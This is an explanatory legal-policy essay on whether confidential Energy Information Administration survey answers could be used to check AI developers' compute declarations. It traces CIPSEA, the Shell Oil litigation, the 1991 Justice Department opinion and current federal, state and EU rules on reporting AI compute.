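# Can federal energy survey data be used to check AI compute declarations? Statistical confidentiality law and the Energy Information Administration

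## Energy surveys, statistical pledges and compute declarations

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency of the United States Department of Energy. It collects data on how the country produces, moves and uses energy, and publishes much of it as totals. Congress set it up in 1977, a few years after the Arab oil embargo had shown how little the federal government knew about the nation's energy supply. *The U.S. Energy Information Administration* (Lawson, Holt and Ratner, 2020), a Congressional Research Service study, reports that officials in those years relied on figures that oil companies chose to provide, nobody could say credibly how severe the shortage was, and rumours spread that loaded tankers were waiting offshore.

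Congress responded with a 1974 statute that allowed an earlier federal energy agency to demand reports and survey answers from anyone "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption". The agency's information-gathering powers later passed to EIA, whose administrator can issue subpoenas, require answers under oath and enter a business to inspect its records. EIA's surveys of energy supply are mandatory, as the American Statistical Association's *Energy Information Administration* notes. A company that does not answer a mandatory survey risks a civil penalty, which in early 2024 could reach $12,937 per violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

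EIA has had less success with data centers. It approached 50 facilities for a pilot study published in 2021 and got nine usable responses. In 2024 it tried to survey cryptocurrency mines, which are specialised data centers, but had trouble with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to approve most federal forms before an agency sends them out. The normal approval process includes two rounds of public comment and takes at least 90 days, but EIA used an emergency procedure instead. A trade association and a mining company sued in Texas, objecting to the penalties and the exposure of proprietary information, among other things, and a federal judge halted the survey. Within about a week, EIA agreed to end it and destroy any data it had collected.

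EIA can act against companies that fail to answer its surveys, but it is not a regulator. It sets no energy standards, issues no licences and brings no cases over how a company uses energy, so EIA itself does not penalise a company for conduct that a truthful answer reveals. In 2008 EIA described itself as an agency that neither formulates nor advocates policy, and its administrator needs nobody's approval for the substance of its statistical reports.

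### The promise behind a statistical form

That arrangement rests on a principle older than EIA, called functional separation, which holds that information given for statistics should not be used against whoever gave it. OMB's *Implementation Guidance for Title V of the E-Government Act* (2006) traces the principle through a series of federal commissions in the 1970s. The Commission on Federal Paperwork stated it most sharply, in October 1977. It held that agencies must never use statistical information for administrative or regulatory purposes, but must make administrative and regulatory information available for statistics, with safeguards.

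For the next quarter-century, the principle had uneven legal support. Of the more than 70 federal agencies that did statistical work, some had strong confidentiality statutes and others had weak ones or none. Congress addressed this in December 2002 with the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which limits data collected under a statistical pledge to statistical use and makes wilful disclosure a felony. It re-enacted the law in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018.

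The act distinguishes between statistical and nonstatistical purposes. A *statistical purpose* is the description, estimation or analysis of groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. It also covers work on the methods behind such estimates, such as drawing up a list to sample from. For example, a statistician might add up the gas bills of every bakery in Ohio to publish the trade's total spending on fuel. A *nonstatistical purpose* is any other use of identifiable data, including, according to the White House guidance, administrative, regulatory, law-enforcement and adjudicatory uses that affect the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular respondent. An inspector who looks up one bakery's answer to check whether its owner misled the tax office is using the data for a nonstatistical purpose, even if the owner turns out to be honest.

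Data are in *identifiable form* when a reader can reasonably infer who the respondent is, directly or indirectly, so removing the name is often not enough. Kirkendall (2003), then EIA's director of statistics and methods, gave an example from the agency's coal tables. EIA withheld New Jersey's industrial coal stocks figure to avoid exposing an individual company. Because it published the figures for New York and Pennsylvania, it also had to withhold the three-state total, or anyone could have found New Jersey's figure by subtraction. The same problem would arise in any state where one or two very large data centers account for most of the load.

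This protection does not cover all of EIA's data. It depends on the *confidentiality pledge*, the statement on a survey form that tells respondents how the agency will use and protect their answers. After the 2002 act, Kirkendall sorted EIA's data into three classes: data under a CIPSEA pledge, data that EIA withholds from the public but may use for nonstatistical purposes, and data that it can publish company by company. The second class exists because older laws had required EIA to share company-specific data with other federal agencies for official purposes, which could include enforcement. A CIPSEA pledge overrides those laws. Kirkendall warned colleagues that once a survey carried the pledge, they could no longer share its answers for nonstatistical purposes with, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency or the Department of Justice. Even then, surveys of energy users seemed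 likely to come under the pledge. In November 2026 EIA proposed its first national survey of data-center energy use under a CIPSEA pledge.

### Who has to declare computing power

A *compute declaration* is a statement by an AI developer or data-center operator to a government about its computing capacity or the computation used to train a model. Capacity is the number of calculations a cluster of chips can perform per second. Training computation is the total number of calculations used to produce one model. Legislators have mostly used training computation to identify the largest models, and American proposals usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

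No federal duty to declare compute appears to be in force in December 2026, though one existed for about a year. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report on the training and on their safety tests, and companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, covered the start of the scheme in January 2024. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

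The leading candidate for a new federal regime, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would not restore what the order required. The bipartisan bill, from July 2026, would place developers of the largest models, those above 10^26 operations including any later fine-tuning, under a new Commerce Department official. But it would not require anyone to report how many operations a model used. The report that a developer must publish with each new model includes its release date, languages, intended use and risk assessments, while the registration statement for large developers covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The bill bans knowingly false statements in the published report only on subjects that the report must cover, so the ban would seem not to apply to a false compute figure that a company volunteered there.

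The bill is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed it with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by the middle of that month. An earlier Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a testing program inside the Department of Energy (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), so the enforcers and EIA's statisticians would work for the same department.

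The executive branch has also made demands of AI companies, but on other matters. In October 2026, a White House task force told them that reporting security incidents involving their models was mandatory, though its statement named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force held its first official meeting a few days later and discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120-day period ends in February 2027.

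Export controls address computing power more directly. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on foreign customers' remote use of advanced American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new licence requirements and a duty on exporters to report certain shipments. These rules govern who can obtain and use the chips, but do not require US developers to declare how much computing power they have.

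The states have gone further than Washington in regulating large models. California, New York and Illinois are the three with frontier safety laws, according to Roll Call. All three frameworks include transparency obligations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and, like the federal bill, does not require developers to publish their operation counts. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

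A threshold of this kind still produces a declaration of sorts. A developer that files as a frontier developer tells the state that it crossed the threshold, while one that files nothing implies that it did not, or that the law exempts it for some other reason. An enforcement agency that wanted to check this implication would need outside evidence of how much computing the company had done, and the filings it receives would not provide that.

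The European Union does ask AI providers for their training compute. Under its AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities that includes the computation used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. A European official can at least ask whether the compute and energy figures are consistent, although both come from the company.

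Electricity use might offer an independent check on compute declarations. Servers and other computing equipment account for roughly half or more of a data center's power demand, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the specialised chips used for AI training can run near their maximum draw for long periods. A site that does far more computing than its owner has declared should therefore use more power than the declared amount would require. How closely power use tracks computing, and whether an annual total can show the difference, are technical questions separate from whether the law allows survey data to be used this way.

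A government that wanted to compare compute declarations with EIA's survey answers could take one of three approaches. It could keep the answers out of enforcement, arguing that companies gave them under a promise and will be less candid if officials break it. It could give enforcement agencies access, arguing that EIA has long shared some company-specific data with other agencies for official use and that a government should not have to ignore facts it already holds. Or it could leave the survey as it is and collect the same facts again, on a form stating that a regulator will use the answers.

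## The case for keeping survey answers out of enforcement

OMB, the federal statistical agencies and the professional bodies that advise them hold that survey answers must stay out of enforcement once an agency has promised to use them only for statistics. They object to a regulator taking a company's electricity use from answers given under that promise, not to the government knowing the figure. A regulator with the legal power to ask the company for it can still do so.

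One reason is that a confidentiality pledge does little to reassure companies if officials can withdraw it. A company that fills in an EIA form in 2027 cannot know what regulators will want in 2030. If officials can set the pledge aside when the data become useful to them, a careful company will answer every question as though a regulator will read it. Limiting the exception to serious cases would not help much, because those are the cases that worry respondents. In 1971, a presidential commission recommended that agencies promise confidentiality only when they have the legal authority to keep the promise, according to the White House's 2007 guidance on CIPSEA.

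Supporters also treat the pledge as a matter of fairness, because a company cannot protect itself from a mandatory survey by staying silent. Stephen Horn, the congressman who introduced CIPSEA in July 2002, expected the bill to improve statistics by making respondents more cooperative. But he thought it "even more important" that the government not abuse the trust of people who had given it data under a pledge. This argument would hold even if breaking the pledge did not harm the statistics.

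Using survey answers for enforcement would be unfair because the government compels them while promising that they will serve only statistics. Compulsion alone would not make it unfair, since the government also compels tax returns and uses them against taxpayers. An enforcement agency that used the answers would also be getting information through a statistical form that it might have had no power to demand itself. OMB worried about a similar shortcut in 1997. It told statistical agencies not to collect data for non-statistical uses unless a statute authorised them to, because it wanted to stop them from stretching a broad statistical mandate to cover such collections.

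Sharing survey answers with regulators could also weaken trust among respondents to other federal surveys. EIA's *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019) lists 11 surveys that carried the confidentiality pledge in 2018, on subjects including gasoline prices, uranium and household energy use. Other statistical agencies make much the same promise under the same act. If EIA gave a data center's answers to a regulator, a gas-storage company would have reason to doubt the same pledge on its own form. When Congress re-enacted CIPSEA, it adopted this reasoning in a formal finding that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete. That finding is a legislature's judgement, and how far respondents behave this way is an empirical question.

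### A promise without a statute

Five years before Congress passed CIPSEA, OMB tried on its own authority to assure respondents that the government would not use their survey answers against them in any action. Its *Order Providing for the Confidentiality of Statistical Information* (1997) covered 12 statistical agencies and units. The order's definition of a statistical purpose was more explicit than the current statute's in that it excluded any use of identifiable data to decide whether someone qualified for a licence or benefit, or whether someone's conduct "was or is in accordance with law". That exclusion would cover checking whether a company's compute declaration was truthful.

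OMB received 22 comments on its draft, of which 17 endorsed the order's objectives and three questioned the principle of functional separation. One federal and two state agencies objected to the restriction on use. States often collect records for administrative purposes and pass them to federal statisticians, who combine them with confidential answers from other sources. The objectors wanted the states to have access to the combined database. OMB refused, because a state could have used it to work out other respondents' confidential answers. It added that the states could still use their own original records however the law allowed.

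A serious weakness of the order was that its protection applied "unless otherwise compelled by law", so it did not protect data that another statute required an agency to hand over. This mattered especially at EIA, where many surveys had begun partly to support energy regulation. The regulatory programmes had since ended, but the statutes behind the surveys were still in force. OMB therefore listed only EIA's energy-use division as covered by the order. On the same day it proposed adding the rest of the agency, so that EIA would have to work out which of its surveys still had regulatory uses.

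The National Academies' *Practice 8*, part of a guide for federal statistical agencies, similarly warns that a court or an executive decision could force agencies to disclose data they had pledged to protect if the pledge rested on policy alone. It calls CIPSEA a landmark for this reason.

### How CIPSEA keeps the promise

The act is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* (2023). Section 3561 defines its terms, and section 3572 contains the main rules on use, disclosure and punishment. Suppose, for example, that a future law requires AI companies to declare their computing to a federal regulator. One company reports to EIA, under a CIPSEA confidentiality pledge, that its data center used 900 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a year. The computing it declared to the regulator would account for only 400 gigawatt-hours.

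CIPSEA protects the figure of 900 if EIA acquired it under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. A form that serves both statisticians and regulators does not meet the second condition, and an agency that plans regulatory uses must announce them beforehand. The pledge does not have to name the act. When a commenter asked that agencies be free to use the words "confidential" and "statistical purposes" as they saw fit, the White House answered that using both in a pledge is enough for the law to apply. Otherwise, two agencies could give respondents the same assurance and mean different things by it.

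A company keeps this protection even if the survey was mandatory. The definition of a respondent includes organisations that an agency requires to answer and those that the answers are about. If the data center's landlord had filled in the form for a building it rented to an AI developer, the developer might therefore count as a respondent too.

Under section 3572(b) of the U.S. Code, EIA's own officers, employees and agents may use protected data only for statistical purposes. An EIA statistician who found the figure of 900 surprising could ask the company whether it had misplaced a decimal point. The statistician could probably also compare the answer with outside records to improve the survey's methods, which counts as a statistical purpose. But the statistician could not compare the figure with the company's declaration to find out whether the company had misled the regulator, because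 that purpose is nonstatistical, even though the arithmetic might be identical.

EIA therefore cannot check the declarations itself, even if it keeps all the survey figures private. Comparing those figures with a company's declaration to help a regulator enforce the rules would break the limit on use. Telling the regulator only that the declaration looked wrong would probably break the limit on disclosure as well, because a verdict on a named company reveals something about that company's survey answer.

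Section 3572(c) separately bars EIA from disclosing protected data in identifiable form for a nonstatistical use unless the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves, and no other law prohibits the disclosure. The company in the example could therefore agree to let EIA send its answer to the regulator. If a landlord had supplied the answer, it is unclear from the text whether the tenant would also have to consent.

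Only the rule on disclosure has an exception for consent. Read literally, that exception could let EIA give the regulator the figure of 900 even though EIA's own staff still could not check the declaration. Congress evidently wanted to bar statisticians from enforcement work, in addition to protecting their files from enforcers.

A regulator might also ask EIA to swear in the regulator's investigators as agents, the act's term for outsiders who work on protected data under EIA's control. EIA uses agents on a large scale. In 2018 it had 446, all contractor employees, compared with 128 federal employees with the same training. But agents may perform only statistical activities, so investigators who took the oath could not use the data for their investigation.

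The Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request government records, does not give the regulator a way to get survey answers either. CIPSEA classes a release under that act as a nonstatistical purpose, and the White House confirms that protected data are exempt from such requests. Without this exemption, a journalist or a rival company could obtain an answer and publish it, and the regulator could then read it.

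The White House guidance also prevents an agency from using its other legal powers in ways that contradict a pledge to use data only for statistical purposes. For instance, the Privacy Act permits some disclosures of personal records for law enforcement, but an agency that has made the pledge cannot rely on that permission. CIPSEA has a separate clause on the older energy statutes.

EIA's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) describes CIPSEA and similar laws as making survey answers immune from legal process, which would include subpoenas and court orders. Section 3572 does not mention either. EIA's position seems to follow from the general ban on disclosure for nonstatistical uses, but a lawyer for the regulator could at least cite that omission.

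An EIA employee or agent who has sworn to observe the two limits commits a class E felony if they wilfully disclose protected data, knowing that the law prohibits it. The maximum punishment is five years in prison, a fine of $250,000, or both. The offence covers only disclosure, so an analyst who used the data to check the company's declaration and told nobody would break the law without committing this crime. Preventing that kind of internal misuse depends more on training, supervision and OMB's oversight than on the criminal penalty. The offence also doesn't apply to a regulator who merely receives the data, unless that person is also an employee or sworn agent of the agency that collected them.

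### Where the promise has exceptions

The White House guidance recognises a few narrow nonstatistical uses, such as genealogical research with old census records. It also covers surveys in which a respondent may reveal child abuse that officials must report by law. An agency can run such a survey under CIPSEA if it clearly tells respondents about the reporting duty in advance and gets their informed consent.

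The child-abuse exception is a weak precedent for warning companies, on a data-center form, that EIA will report any sign of a false compute declaration. The exception covers a legal duty that arises incidentally in a survey with another purpose, while the warning would make checking declarations one of the form's purposes. It would also be hard to say that a company consented freely if it faced a fine for not answering.

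A larger exception is that Congress can override the pledge. The re-enacted CIPSEA yields to any inconsistent law passed after December 17, 2002, the date of the original act, to the extent of the conflict. A future AI statute could therefore open EIA's survey answers to a regulator. The supporters' argument against revocable promises applies to Congress as much as to an agency, but the pledge, though close to absolute for the officials who work under it, does not bind a later Congress.

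### How literally EIA reads its pledge

When EIA adopted its CIPSEA pledge in 2004, it promised that only its own personnel and sworn agents would see survey answers, and that they would use them only for statistics. The Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which Congress passed in December 2015, made the first promise difficult to keep. It required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to protect the internet traffic of civilian agencies, which DHS did with a system called Einstein 3A.

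The system scans traffic entering and leaving an agency for known signs of malicious software. When it finds one, it moves the suspicious packets, the small units of data sent over the internet, to a secure area where DHS staff can inspect them. EIA realised that a packet might contain part of a survey answer, so it could no longer promise that only its own people and agents would see the answers.

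EIA changed the pledge in January 2017 through an emergency approval, effective on the day of publication. Under the new wording, EIA told respondents that their information "will be used for statistical purposes only and is confidential by law" and promised not to disclose answers in identifiable form without consent. EIA also added a sentence about cybersecurity screening and removed the promise about who would see the answers. In June, it asked OMB to make the change permanent (*Agency Information Collection Extension*, 2017).

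The risk that led EIA to reword its pledge was remote. A DHS analyst looking for malware might have glimpsed part of a company's answer about, for example, natural gas storage. The analyst would have had no interest in the company and, as EIA noted, could use the monitoring only to protect information and computer systems. EIA still decided that this possibility made its old wording untrue. An agency that reads its promises this strictly could hardly send a company's answers to an AI regulator after pledging to use them only for statistical purposes.

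EIA later changed its warning about penalties too. In the January 2017 version, it warned that employees and agents could face jail or a fine for making identifiable answers public. By 2018 the warning applied to anyone who "willfully discloses" them, which is closer to the statute. The difference would matter in an enforcement case, because an official who privately passed one company's answer to a regulator would have disclosed it without making it public.

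The episode also partly supports the sceptics. Congress passed a law for its own reasons, and EIA removed part of a promise that respondents had relied on for more than a decade. EIA asked for public comment only after the new wording was in force. But it announced the change openly and left the promise of statistical use intact.

### The 2024 rule on statistical agencies

CIPSEA restricts what people may do with protected data, but a statistical agency also depends on a parent department for money, computers and legal advice, and that department may have enforcement duties of its own. Congress addressed this when it re-enacted the law in 2018 by giving statistical agencies four duties and requiring other agencies to support them. Statistical agencies must produce relevant and timely statistics, work credibly and accurately, remain objective, and protect the trust of those who supply data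 by ensuring that the data stay confidential and are used only for statistical purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* traces these duties to an earlier OMB policy directive.

OMB's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), a regulation that took effect on December 10, 2024, sets out the details. It covers 16 agencies and units, including EIA. The U.S. Chief Statistician (2024), who leads OMB's statistical office, said the duties were not new but thought agencies needed clear rules to carry them out.

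The most important provisions for EIA concern the Department of Energy, which must submit a separate budget request for EIA and let it control its own website. EIA's administrator must have appropriate authority over the agency's statistical products and activities, and can ask the department to delegate powers the agency needs for its four duties. If Congress placed an AI testing programme in the same department, as one Senate bill proposes, officials there could not treat EIA's survey files as a shared departmental resource.

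The rule still appears to be in force. It is in a December 2025 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), and OMB's *2026 Agenda of Federal Regulations* (2026), published in August, lists no planned change to it. The rule gives parent departments until December 10, 2026 to revise any policies or structures that stop their statistical agencies from meeting the four duties.

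A recent order at another department suggests that this independence has limits. On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted how the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may protect the identities behind their published figures. According to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), by APDU, an association of people who use public data, the two agencies may now only withhold figures or make them less detailed, and can no longer use a range of newer mathematical techniques. APDU expects the order to reduce privacy, the usability of the data, or both, and reports that it has already delayed one major census product indefinitely.

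The order does not apply to EIA, and it does not let anyone use survey answers for enforcement. But it came 18 months after OMB's rule took effect, and it shows a parent department deciding a technical question that statisticians would normally settle themselves. The Energy Department might one day try to direct EIA's methods in a similar way. It could not authorise the use of answers collected under a confidentiality pledge for enforcement, because a departmental order cannot override the statute that bans it.

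## The case for giving enforcement agencies access

Suppose again that a company reports using 900 gigawatt-hours of electricity to EIA, but declares to an AI regulator only enough computing to account for 400. Under CIPSEA, the government has the figure that casts doubt on the declaration, but the officials who check the declaration cannot see it. Enforcement officials have objected to arrangements like this for more than a century. They argue that once the government has lawfully obtained a fact about a company, any federal official with a legitimate use for it should be able to see it.

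In 1962, Emanuel Celler, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, argued forcefully for giving antitrust officials access to census returns. The Supreme Court had just allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to demand a paper company's own copies of its census forms, and Congress was considering a bill to protect such copies. According to *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, Anderson and Seltzer's history of these disputes, Celler opposed the bill and wanted Congress to open the original returns to antitrust officials as well. He said that the administration of justice should not become "blind man's buff, played by different departments of the same government", but Congress passed the bill.

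One argument for access is that it avoids collecting the same data twice. In 1953 the FTC complained that the Census Bureau would not share facts that the commission had the legal power to get from companies itself. The commission could either ask companies the same questions again or do without the answers. Businesses also had an interest in sharing, because they had to fill in the extra forms.

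Investigators also wanted the answers companies gave to statistical agencies because they expected those answers to be more honest. Edwin Goldfield, a senior Census Bureau official in the 1950s, recalled telling FTC staff that they could copy a blank census form, put the commission's name on it and send it to any company they liked. They replied that this would not work, because a company would answer the Census Bureau truthfully, expecting no harm, but would treat the same questions from the FTC as a request to testify against itself.

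The same reasoning applies to AI. If the regulator asked a company that had understated its computing about its electricity use, the company would know which answer matched its declaration. It would have had less reason to adjust its answer to an earlier EIA survey conducted for another purpose. But this advantage depends on companies not expecting the regulator to see their EIA answers, so it would probably shrink once the first case became public.

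Supporters of access can argue that the government should stop promising to use survey answers only for statistics, at least for facts that matter to law enforcement. This would not break a promise, because a company would know when it filled in the form that enforcement officials might read it. Celler held roughly this position, since he wanted Congress to change the law. The Justice Department has sometimes gone further and sought answers that companies had already given in confidence.

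### Oil statistics before EIA

The Justice Department based its legal argument for access on the Federal Reports Act of 1942, which Congress passed partly to spare businesses duplicate forms. The act directed agencies to share information as fully as practicable. An agency could pass on even confidential answers if the receiving agency could demand the same facts itself, under criminal penalties for refusal. Statisticians understood this provision as a way for two statistical agencies to share one survey. After the war, Justice Department lawyers argued that their power to subpoena documents for a grand jury met the condition. That reading would have opened a large share of the government's business surveys to antitrust investigators.

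In February 1957, after gasoline prices jumped during the Suez crisis, the Attorney General asked the Interior Department for all its petroleum files. The files included survey answers that companies had volunteered to the Bureau of Mines, on a form that let them refuse disclosure to anyone except defense agencies. The bureau's director resisted for more than a year and suggested that the Justice Department subpoena the companies instead, but his superiors overruled him.

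A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for price fixing in May 1958, and a judge acquitted them in February 1960, as soon as the prosecution had presented its case. Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute over the bureau's files played any part in the trial. The episode is therefore a precedent for giving enforcement agencies access, but weak evidence that access helps them win cases.

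### *Shell Oil v. Department of Energy*

When Congress set up EIA in 1977, it required the agency to collect financial reports from the major energy producers, in enough detail to analyse competition in the industry. EIA designed Form EIA-28 for this purpose and sent it to 27 companies in October 1978, asking about their finances and operations in 1977 and 1978. It also told them when it would pass their individual figures to the Justice Department, the FTC, the Secretary of the Interior or the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office.

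Under EIA's criteria, an agency had to ask in writing and state that it needed the data for its lawful duties. EIA would give the company ten days' notice before handing the data over. The agency also had to promise not to disclose the figures, except in proceedings in which it "is or might be involved", in response to a public-records request, or to Congress or its auditors. Before any of these disclosures, the agency had to give EIA and the company another ten days' notice. These rules gave a company time to object, but they did not prevent an antitrust agency from using the company's figures against it.

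Eight of the companies, including Shell, Texaco, Gulf and Mobil, sued in March 1979. They argued that antitrust officials had turned a tool for energy planning into one for gathering evidence. The government did not dispute that Justice Department and FTC staff had actively helped design the form, partly to get information for antitrust work, or that EIA had adopted many of their suggestions.

In August 1979, Judge Stapleton ruled for the government in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*. He noted that the antitrust agencies had not gotten everything they wanted. The companies' own four-volume analysis suggested that EIA had rejected more than half of the agencies' suggestions outright. For example, EIA had refused to ask oil companies to divide their profits between refining and marketing.

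More important for the ruling, the companies could not name one question on the form that was useless for energy policy. Congress had told the Energy Department to foster competition among energy suppliers, so information about competition was also useful for energy planning. With AI, a question that regulators had added to an EIA form might be harder to defend than the antitrust questions were. Electricity use is plainly an energy matter, but Congress has not made the honesty of compute declarations one of EIA's concerns.

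Stapleton added that the form would be valid even if EIA had no right to share the answers. A court could stop a later misuse of the data, but the risk of misuse would not be a reason to stop EIA from collecting them.

The companies also argued that sharing was illegal under the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless another law authorises it. Stapleton assumed, without deciding, that the Act applied to disclosures between agencies. He then found that the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, whose powers had passed to EIA, authorised the sharing.

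Section 12(f) of that act protects trade secrets from public release. But it says the Comptroller General or the administrator "shall" disclose them "to other Federal Government departments, agencies, and officials for official use upon request", in a way designed to preserve their confidentiality. This is the basis of what EIA calls official-use disclosure. Stapleton also relied on a 1976 addition to the act, which created a national energy information system. Under the U.S. Code, that system must meet the needs of federal officials who make energy policy, as well as those of the department and Congress.

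The companies had a good reply on section 12(f). The committee that settled the final text in 1974 had written that the administrator's power to disclose covered only information received from the Comptroller General. EIA had collected the Form EIA-28 answers itself, so on that reading the section did not apply. Stapleton admitted that the committee's report supported the companies. But he followed the literal text, because it contained no such limit and the companies had not explained why Congress would let its auditor share energy data with other agencies while forbidding the administrator to share the same kind of data. This is the most doubtful step in his reasoning, though judges who give little weight to committee reports would probably accept it.

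Stapleton thought sharing did little harm to confidentiality because the receiving agency had to protect the data as EIA did. A trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, and they don't learn it when one federal office sends it to another. His argument covers companies that worry about rivals reading the form, but not companies that fear prosecution.

The Federal Reports Act gave extra protection to answers that an agency had declared confidential when it collected them, but EIA had made no such declaration for Form EIA-28. Stapleton therefore did not have to decide whether EIA could share answers it had promised to keep confidential.

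The companies appealed. In *Shell Oil Company v. the Department of Energy* (1980), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling in a short opinion, essentially for Stapleton's reasons. Stapleton had concluded that EIA was "authorized" to disclose the data, while the appeals court said that section 12(f) "directs" the administrator to disclose them on request. This difference in wording did not matter in 1980, because EIA wanted to share the data.

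In March 1981 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, which left the lower court's decision standing without endorsing it. Justice Powell dissented, counting 7,200 separate requests for information on a form that companies had to complete. He wrote that prosecutors might obtain through EIA what legal safeguards would stop them from obtaining directly, which would give them a "blanket discovery authority".

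Stapleton said that companies could raise those rights if an agency brought a case against them. But by then investigators would already have read the figures, and a company might never learn how much its answers had guided the investigation. The notice EIA promised in 1979 would have helped, but it was part of EIA's own criteria, and section 12(f) does not mention it.

### The oil price investigations and the 1991 opinion

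In the *Shell Oil* case, EIA had defended its right to share company data with antitrust officials, but about ten years later it refused to share such data. The Justice Department had opened investigations into alleged price fixing by oil companies after heating oil prices rose in December 1989, and again as prices rose during the Persian Gulf crisis. It asked EIA for individual firms' data. EIA replied that it was a statistical agency and that the data should not be used for law enforcement. According to Anderson and Seltzer, the department closed its investigation without getting the data.

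The Justice Department did not accept EIA's view of the law, however. On March 20, 1991, its Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, concluded that EIA had no right to refuse to share company-specific data. According to EIA's *Confidentiality of Information on EIA Electric Power Surveys*, the opinion held that the 1974 act requires EIA to give such data to the Justice Department, or any other federal agency, on request for official use, "which may include enforcement of Federal law".

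The office left the opinion, and so its full reasoning, out of its published volume for 1991. The conclusion closely follows the wording of section 12(f), which says that the information "shall" be disclosed. The appeals court's description of the section as a direction would have supported that reading. But *Shell Oil* did not settle the point, because nobody in that case asked a court to force EIA to disclose anything.

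Section 12(f) contains no exception that would have let EIA refuse to share data because sharing would make companies less willing to cooperate with its surveys. Congress knew how to write such an exception, as the U.S. Code's *Access by Director to energy information* shows. That provision, which dates from 1976, gives EIA access to other agencies' energy data but lets those agencies refuse if disclosure would significantly impair their work.

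It could also have relied on the requirement to preserve confidentiality, since a prosecutor who reads out a company's figures in open court would hardly meet it. That argument has some force, but section 12(f) itself allows disclosure to a court under a court order. The requirement therefore seems meant to prevent careless or unnecessary publication, not to ban enforcement.

The Justice Department's later opinion, *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999), dealt with a housing-finance regulator that wanted to share company data with other financial regulators. It repeats a presumption from a 1985 opinion that federal agencies may freely share the information they collect with each other. The presumption rests partly on the President's control over the executive branch. Under it, Congress can restrict such sharing only through legislation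 that "leaves no doubt" about its intent.

If the office started from the same presumption in 1991, EIA had a weak case, because it could cite a long statistical tradition and its own policy but no statute that clearly barred prosecutors from its files. The 1991 opinion also helps explain why OMB was so cautious about EIA in its 1997 confidentiality order, which could not have protected data covered by section 12(f).

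The opinion left EIA with less discretion than it had after *Shell Oil*. An agency that is permitted but not required to share data can weigh each request, ask for a narrower one, or refuse when sharing could damage a survey. After 1991, EIA had to comply whenever a federal agency had an official use for the data, even if EIA's statisticians objected to that use.

### Congress's answer for pledged data

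Congress enacted the clear prohibition in 2002. Besides CIPSEA's general ban on nonstatistical disclosure, it wrote a clause for EIA alone, now section 3564(d) of Title 44 (full text on FindLaw). The clause covers data that EIA acquired under a pledge of confidentiality and designated for exclusively statistical purposes. EIA may not disclose such data in identifiable form for nonstatistical purposes under the energy laws that the clause lists.

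Section 12 of the 1974 act comes first in the list, which removes the basis of both *Shell Oil* and the 1991 opinion for pledged data. The clause also covers:

- Section 59 of the same act, under which EIA must promptly give energy information to Congress on request, as the U.S. Code provides.
- Section 11 of the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act, another 1974 law, which opened data to the Attorney General, the FTC and several other bodies that needed them for their duties.
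- Section 205 of the law that created the Energy Department. The U.S. Code (2004) shows that it requires EIA to supply information to other offices in the department on request.

One Senate bill would place an AI testing program in the Energy Department. If the clause did not cover section 205, the program's staff could try to get survey answers from EIA as employees of the same department, and would not need to rely on section 12(f).

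The list omits a 1974 act on nonnuclear energy research, which Stapleton discussed in *Shell Oil*. That act has its own provision for giving proprietary information to the Attorney General, the FTC and other agencies. CIPSEA's general ban still covers pledged data and makes no exception for the act, so an enforcement agency would probably fail if it argued that Congress left the act out on purpose.

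Other parts of section 3564 give enforcement agencies little more. One preserves OMB's power to order agencies to share data, but only where sharing is consistent with other law, which includes CIPSEA. Another lets a statistical agency send answers to law enforcement for the prosecution of false statements made to the agency itself, so it would not cover a company that answered EIA truthfully but lied to an AI regulator.

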